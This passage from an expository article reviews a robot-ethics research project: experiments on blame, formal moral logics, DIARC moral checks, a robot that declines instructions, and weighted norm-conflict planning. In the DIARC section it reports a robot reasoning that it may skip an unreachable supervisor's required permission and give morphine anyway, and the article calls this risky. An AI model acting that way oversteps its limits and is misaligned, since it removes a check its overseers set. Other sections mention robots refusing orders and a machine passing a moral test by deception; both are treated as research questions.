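### Later replications

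Later work has given the result from the mine some support, despite the failed experiment of 2016. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (2021), Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz ran two experiments comparing participants in Japan and the United States, because all the earlier experiments had used Americans. They found that patterns of blame for robots that fail to intervene were parallel in the two countries.

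The most thorough test was *People's Judgments of Humans and Robots in a Classic Moral Dilemma* (2025), in which Malle, Scheutz and colleagues reported 13 studies with more than 7,000 participants. People held humans and robots to broadly similar norms. The only robust difference in blame was that people blamed robots more than humans for declining to sacrifice one person for many. The team suggested that people sympathise with a human who faces an impossible choice but not with a robot that does, though the evidence for this was mixed.

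This seems to fit poorly with the 2016 figures, which show a large gap in blame for acting but a gap of only four to seven points for inaction. The people who refused to blame a machine may explain part of the mismatch. Many of them set the slider to zero, which lowered the robot's average blame for both decisions and hid some of the extra blame for inaction.

The 2015 claim about different norms has held up less well. In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Malle and Scheutz (2021) summarised their research as showing that people impose the same norms on human and artificial agents.

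Other groups have found different patterns. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes more than 80 experiments from which researchers concluded that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. A University of Helsinki group showed participants pictures of robots, including a very human-looking one called "iClooney". People thought its decisions less ethical than the same decisions by a human or a traditional-looking robot, according to Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception*. Malle and Scheutz had found that people treated a humanoid robot much like a human, so both groups think appearance matters but disagree about its effect.

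People do not always blame machines more than humans. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* calls the evidence mixed and strongly dependent on context. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites experiments on self-driving cars with different results. In one, people blamed the automated driver less than the human when the two shared control and both made mistakes. In another, people blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested.

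### Imagined robots and the question of trust

All of the team's dilemma experiments asked people to judge an imaginary robot in a story a few paragraphs long. Malle and Scheutz had good reason to use stories, since nobody can stage a real choice between one death and four. But a reader who loses nothing by either decision may judge differently from a miner's widow or a soldier in the same unit. Small changes, such as rewording a single phrase or reordering the questions, also affected the results. Mechanical Turk workers are more varied than the students psychologists often rely on, but they do not represent the sailors and casualties Bello had in mind.

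The exclusions in the drone study may also have made its groups differ in ways other than the agent they read about. The team assigned participants to agents at random, then dropped about half of those who judged the drone and nobody who judged the pilot. Malle and colleagues replied that most of the people they dropped gave the machine little or no blame whatever it decided, so including them would only lower the machine's average blame.

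Public attitudes may also have changed. In 2016 Malle and Scheutz suspected that most people had no clear idea of what an "AI" was and so judged it as they would judge anyone. Many people have since talked to one, so they might respond differently to the same story today.

The 2016 experiments came closest to the concerns of Bello's call when they measured trust. Participants rated on seven-point scales how far they would trust the agent as a co-worker, how comfortable they would be relying on it in a dangerous task, how intelligent it was and how well its colleagues liked it. In Experiment 3 the human averaged 4.9 and the artificial agents between 4.1 and 4.3. In Experiment 1 participants gave higher ratings to agents that diverted the train than to those that did not. They did so even for the human, whom they blamed more for diverting the train than for not diverting it. Blame is therefore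 a poor guide to trust, and a robot designed to attract as little blame as possible would not necessarily be one that people wanted to work with.

People may also object to a machine making the decision at all. Bigman and Gray reported nine studies covering driving, law, medicine and the military in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018). Participants disliked leaving moral decisions to machines, partly because they thought machines lack a complete mind.

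None of these experiments answered the call's question about whether human-like variation and everyday explanations would make people trust a system more. The agents in the team's stories made a single decision and gave no reasons for it, so participants could not compare methods or explanations. Malle had told Brown University that his lab would test the team's prototype by asking whether people found its explanations convincing and would leave a loved one in its care, but that test required a working robot.

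## What the project built: moral logic and robot software

Two laboratories did most of the building. Bringsjord's group at Rensselaer wrote formal logics that a robot could use to reason about its obligations and prove its conclusions. Scheutz's group at Tufts added moral checks to DIARC, its existing cognitive architecture for robots.

### Layers of moral reasoning

Bringsjord wanted every decision to go through a very quick ethical check, so that the robot would use slower reasoning only when it had to. The project page at Tufts University describes a hierarchy of formal systems. The first level only flags morally charged situations, and its design borrows from the software behind Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer. The second level mixes deduction with analogy. Higher levels use slower, more expressive logics that can represent what different people believe and what they are obliged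 to do.

To illustrate the problem, Rensselaer described a robot medic that is carrying urgently needed medicine to a field hospital when it comes across a Marine with a broken thigh bone. Rensselaer raised the questions the robot would face without answering them, but the plan suggests how each level might contribute to an answer.

The quick check would only have to detect a wounded person and an order that would take the robot past him. The second level could then compare the case with a familiar one, such as an ambulance crew that passes a crash on its way to another emergency. The crew would radio for help and keep going. Deduction can test whether that answer also applies to the robot, and it does not if the robot's radio is dead. In that case, the slower logics would have to compare the duty to deliver the medicine with the duty to help, given the robot's information about how long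 the hospital can wait.

If the robot stops, it faces a second problem. The Marine may die of internal bleeding unless the robot applies traction, a steady pull on the broken leg, which will cause him intense pain. A simple rule against causing pain would forbid the treatment. A richer logic could distinguish pain that comes with saving a life from pain inflicted for its own sake, and so prove that the treatment is permitted. The team also planned software to turn such proofs into explanations in English.

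A proof guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the premises. If the robot has misjudged the bleeding, or a programmer has left out an obligation, the action can be wrong even though the proof is valid. But someone can inspect the premises afterwards and find the mistake.

Bringsjord's laboratory, the RAIR Lab, tested this kind of reasoning in PAGI World, a two-dimensional simulated environment. A robot had to treat two injured soldiers with only one health pack. It reasoned in the Deontic Cognitive Event Calculus, a logic that combines obligations with statements about events and beliefs. The robot first detected the dilemma and searched for a creative solution, such as dividing the pack. If no solution satisfied its obligations well enough, it chose one soldier anyway. The lab contrasted this with an earlier experiment by Alan Winfield and colleagues, in which a robot with a very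 simple ethical rule could hesitate between two people in danger and save neither.

### A robot tempted to take revenge

Researchers at Rensselaer also hoped to express emotions such as vengefulness in logic. The RAIR Lab's example is a robot that has taken an enemy soldier prisoner and wants to hurt him. If it did, it would be acting against its own better judgment, which philosophers call akrasia. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu, Si and a colleague published a paper on "akratic robots" in 2014, and the lab demonstrated the reasoning in a video.

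To resist, the robot needs a formal definition of akrasia, so that it can recognise a case, and the ability to reason about actions it has not taken. It can then prove that if it had hurt the prisoner, it would have acted against its own judgment. A robot without this check would act on its strongest desire.

An engineer could avoid the problem by not giving the robot a desire for revenge. Scheutz seemed to favour this when he said in an interview for GCN's *Can we delegate moral decisions to robots?* that stress and negative emotions would not affect the robots' decisions. He also wanted robots to follow human moral reasoning well enough to understand why a person might reach a different conclusion. A formal account of revenge may be more useful for that, since a robot guarding prisoners alongside soldiers would need to recognise the soldiers' temptation to take revenge.

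### Moral checks in DIARC

DIARC links a robot's perception, language and action. One component interprets speech, another stores beliefs, and others manage goals and carry out scripts, which are sequences of actions for achieving those goals. Scheutz and Malle described the first moral additions in 2014. Each script could now have a list of forbidden actions. If an action in the script was on the list, the software looked for a permitted alternative. If it found none, it could use a moral reasoner to judge whether refusing would be worse than breaking the rule. Unless the reasoner approved the action, the script failed. The software recorded each of these steps, and the robot could later use the record to explain itself.

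A second addition let designers forbid outcomes. Telling a care robot never to let a patient become dehydrated is easier than listing everything that could cause dehydration. But the robot must then work out whether an action implies the forbidden outcome, and that reasoning may never finish. Scheutz and Malle did not yet know how best to limit it.

They also showed how a robot might reason its way out of the morphine dilemma. If "ought" implies "can", the robot has no duty to obtain permission from a supervisor it cannot reach. It could drop that duty, give the drug and report its reasoning afterwards. This inference is risky because the rule may exist precisely to stop a robot from medicating people when nobody can check its judgment.

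### When a robot should decline an instruction

Most earlier robots could refuse an instruction only because they did not know how to follow it or were unable to. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, listed five conditions that should hold before a robot accepts:

- **Knowledge:** it knows how to do the task.
- **Capacity:** it is physically able to do it.
- **Priority and timing:** it can do it now, given its other goals.
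- **Social role:** its relationship to the speaker obliges it to obey.
- **Permissibility:** the task would not violate a norm.

They tested part of this scheme on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, standing near the edge of a surface. When a person told it to walk forward, its sonar detected no surface ahead, so it declined and gave that reason. The person repeated the order. The robot had now stored the fact about the edge, and its rules classified the walk as unsafe, so it refused without trying. The person then promised to catch it. This created an exception to the safety rule, and the robot walked forward at the next request.

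In the exchange, the robot changes its answer for a relevant reason, but the published rules include no check on whether the promise is true, so someone who wanted to break the robot could have lied. The robot's explanations also depended on hand-written cases. Briggs and Scheutz called the work a proof of concept and planned to test it with people giving the robot orders.

In *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues later combined this engineering with research on human-robot interaction. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) cites the 2015 paper and later work in which Scheutz and two colleagues argued that a machine can disobey only if it can also obey.

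### Planning when norms conflict

In the Nao experiment, a single safety rule was enough to block an action. But a robot with several norms may be unable to obey them all. In standard deontic logic, two obligations that cannot both be met can imply that everything is obligatory. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) developed a method that avoids this problem and allows for uncertainty about what an action will cause.

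Each norm is a pair (w, φ), where the weight w is a positive number that represents the norm's importance and φ is a formula in linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. The robot's world is a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action will lead from one state to another.

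At every time step, the robot chooses an action and also decides whether to keep or suspend each norm. Suspending a norm costs its weight. Among plans that let the robot satisfy its norms apart from these suspensions, the software looks for the one with the lowest expected cost:

E [ Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ wᵢ sᵢ(t) ]

Here sᵢ(t) is 1 if the robot suspends norm i at step t and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ is slightly less than 1, so later violations count less and the total stays finite.

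Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot. The robot had a weight of 1 for keeping the rooms clean, 5 for not interrupting people, 200 for avoiding damage to itself, and 40,000 for preventing injury to humans. When it found broken glass and could not warn anyone, there was a one-in-eight chance at each step that a person would walk in and be hurt. Leaving the glass for one step therefore carried an expected penalty of at least 5,001 (40,000 × 0.125, plus 1 for the dirty floor). The robot vacuumed up the glass because the damage to itself carried a penalty of only 200.

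In another test, the robot could interrupt the person's phone call to give a warning. The expected penalty for interrupting was about 4, and the penalty for leaving the glass on the floor forever was 100, so the robot gave the warning and left the glass. This result depends heavily on the discount factor, γ. If γ were 0.995 instead of 0.99, the penalty for a permanently dirty floor would be 200, and the robot would do better to damage itself by cleaning up.

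The method can also handle the two wounded soldiers. The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Soldier A is more badly hurt than soldier B, so the norm that A should always have treatment has a weight of 10, and the same norm for B has a weight of 4. The robot has one health pack, and another will arrive in three minutes. Each step lasts one minute, and γ is 0.9. A soldier who waits goes untreated for three steps, which adds a penalty of 2.71 (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) times his weight. If the robot splits the pack, there is a 70% chance that both halves work and a 30% chance that neither does.

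| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Give the pack to A | 4 × 2.71 | 10.84 |
| Split the pack | 0.3 × (10 + 4) × 2.71 | 11.38 |
| Give the pack to B | 10 × 2.71 | 27.10 |
| Do nothing | (10 + 4) × 2.71 | 37.94 |

The robot gives the pack to A, but would split it if the chance of success rose above about 71%. If the soldiers' weights were equal and the robot could not split the pack, treating either one would carry the same penalty, and doing nothing would carry twice that penalty. The robot could pick either soldier and would have no reason to freeze.

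Most of the moral judgment is in the weights, which people have to supply. The robot also needs to know the probability of every outcome, and Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledged that this is rarely known in practice. The computation grows exponentially with the number of norms. Four norms give 16 combinations of keeping and suspending at each step, and 20 norms give more than a million.

More recently, Scheutz and Daniel Little have continued this approach by using simple deontic constraints in reinforcement learning, where a machine learns by trial and error from rewards. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), which is about building norms into such machines, cites their paper.

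### Learning norms and their weights

A robot can learn the weights by watching what people do. In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, Kasenberg and Scheutz started with a known set of norms and calculated the weights that best fit observed behaviour. If medics consistently treat the worse injury first, for example, the robot can infer that this norm has the greater weight.

Sarathy's method for learning norms allows for people who disagree or are unsure. It gives each norm in each setting a range of support instead of a single number. Suppose eight out of ten people say you must be quiet in a library, one says you need not, and one does not know. The support for the norm then lies between 0.8 and 0.9, and the width of the range shows how much is still unknown. When the range is wide, a robot could ask someone before acting.

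Bello returned to the subject as a researcher. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) defined a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a given context that enough people in the community follow and demand that others follow. Queuing to buy coffee is a norm because people expect it of each other, while putting milk in the coffee is a preference, since many people do it but nobody demands it.

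On this account, a robot must represent what a norm requires, how common it is and how strongly people demand it. The robot must also recognise its surroundings, because 95% of the norms people listed for everyday scenes applied to only one scene. In 2019 Malle and colleagues thought robots could not yet understand scenes well enough, and suggested starting in places with few contexts, such as nursing homes.

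Malle and colleagues also explained why a robot cannot learn norms from observation alone. On a hot beach, many people eat ice cream and many queue for it, but only the queuing follows a norm. Prohibitions are even harder to observe, because there is usually nothing to see when people obey them. They therefore recommended giving a robot a starting set of norms, which it could revise through instruction, observation and people's approval or disapproval. This leaves open who chooses the starting set. Scheutz told GCN in 2014 that the choice belonged to those who deploy the robots, within national and international law.

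The 2019 paper and the norm-conflict paper acknowledge an ONR grant whose number dates it to fiscal 2016, two years after the project's original grant. Kasenberg and Scheutz identify it as a MURI grant, and Tufts lists their paper among the project's publications, so it may continue the original award under a new number.

### The team's case against rival methods

The team's preference for explicit norms led it to criticise two other approaches. In 2016 Thomas Arnold and Scheutz argued against a "moral Turing test", in which a machine passes if judges cannot tell its moral answers from a person's. They objected that a machine could pass by deception or with poor reasoning, and that imitating people is too low a standard for a machine that could do better. They wanted designers to verify how a system reasons and predict how it will perform in real settings. This is a stronger test, but it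 is difficult to apply when designers cannot read the system's reasoning.

In 2017 Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz criticised learning values only through inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers people's goals from their behaviour. Malle and colleagues restated part of this case in 2019. Without additions, the method cannot distinguish actions that benefit the person from actions that benefit the community. A robot observing a classroom might also classify the teacher's standing up and talking as rule-breaking, because it has no information that different norms apply to teachers and students. And a machine that has learned only which action is best has no separate norms to cite when someone asks it to explain its choice.

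Defenders of the method could add people's roles and past events to what the machine observes. This would answer the classroom example, and Kasenberg and Scheutz's own planner similarly keeps a record of each norm's history. The objection about explanation is harder to answer, since predicting behaviour more accurately still does not produce a stated rule.

### Demonstrations, released software and use

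The project page promised "rigorous, demanding demonstrations" of robots acting ethically amid changing conditions and competing values. The published demonstrations are much simpler. Briggs and Scheutz used a real robot, and filmed similar refusals when an obstacle blocked the robot's way or the speaker lacked authority. Bringsjord's group also used real robots, in a test of self-awareness. A robot was told that it might have been silenced, heard itself speak, and worked out that it had not been. The two-soldier dilemma and the vacuum cleaner were simulations. None of this work shows a robot handling a case as complicated as the robot medic's from start to finish.

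The team also promised to release most of its reasoning hierarchy and language software as open source. The RAIR Lab published several pieces, including the source code for PAGI World, two programs that find proofs in its logic, and a parser that translates a restricted form of English into that logic. These are useful research tools, but they don't make up the full hierarchy described in the plan.

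DIARC has continued to develop. Scheutz, Williams and colleagues (2019) reported in *An Overview of the Distributed Integrated Affect and Reflection Cognitive DIARC Architecture* that it could learn new actions, rules and norms from a single spoken instruction. In *Sous Chef?*, Scheutz, Wyss and Peterson (2025) taught a team of robots through conversation to assemble fast food.

Language models have changed the problem since the project began. In Tufts Now's *Building in Guardrails on Robots and AI* (2024), Scheutz noted that companies were exploring the use of language models to generate robots' actions, and called for safeguards that reflect social norms. DIARC's moral checks need explicit descriptions of the world, but a neural network may go straight from camera images to movements. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) describes a possible way to supply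 those descriptions. In simulation, researchers connected DIARC to OpenVLA, a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements, and translated the model's internal activity into statements that DIARC could store as beliefs. A moral reasoner could in principle check those statements, but a correct translation does not ensure that the robot will behave well.

Scheutz and Sarathy have also begun to test directly how well language models understand norms. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) presents test cases in which a model must use social norms to work out which object a person means. For example, someone who asks a robot for "the cup" at dinner probably means a clean one, even if a used one is closer. One of the researchers works at the Army Research Laboratory, so military interest in the subject has outlasted the Navy's original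 grant.

None of the project's papers or web pages reports that the Navy adopted the software. Academic publications would not necessarily mention adoption, and a basic research grant did not require it. Scheutz also has a commercial route as president and chief executive of the company Thinking Robots, according to the Robotics Summit, an industry conference.
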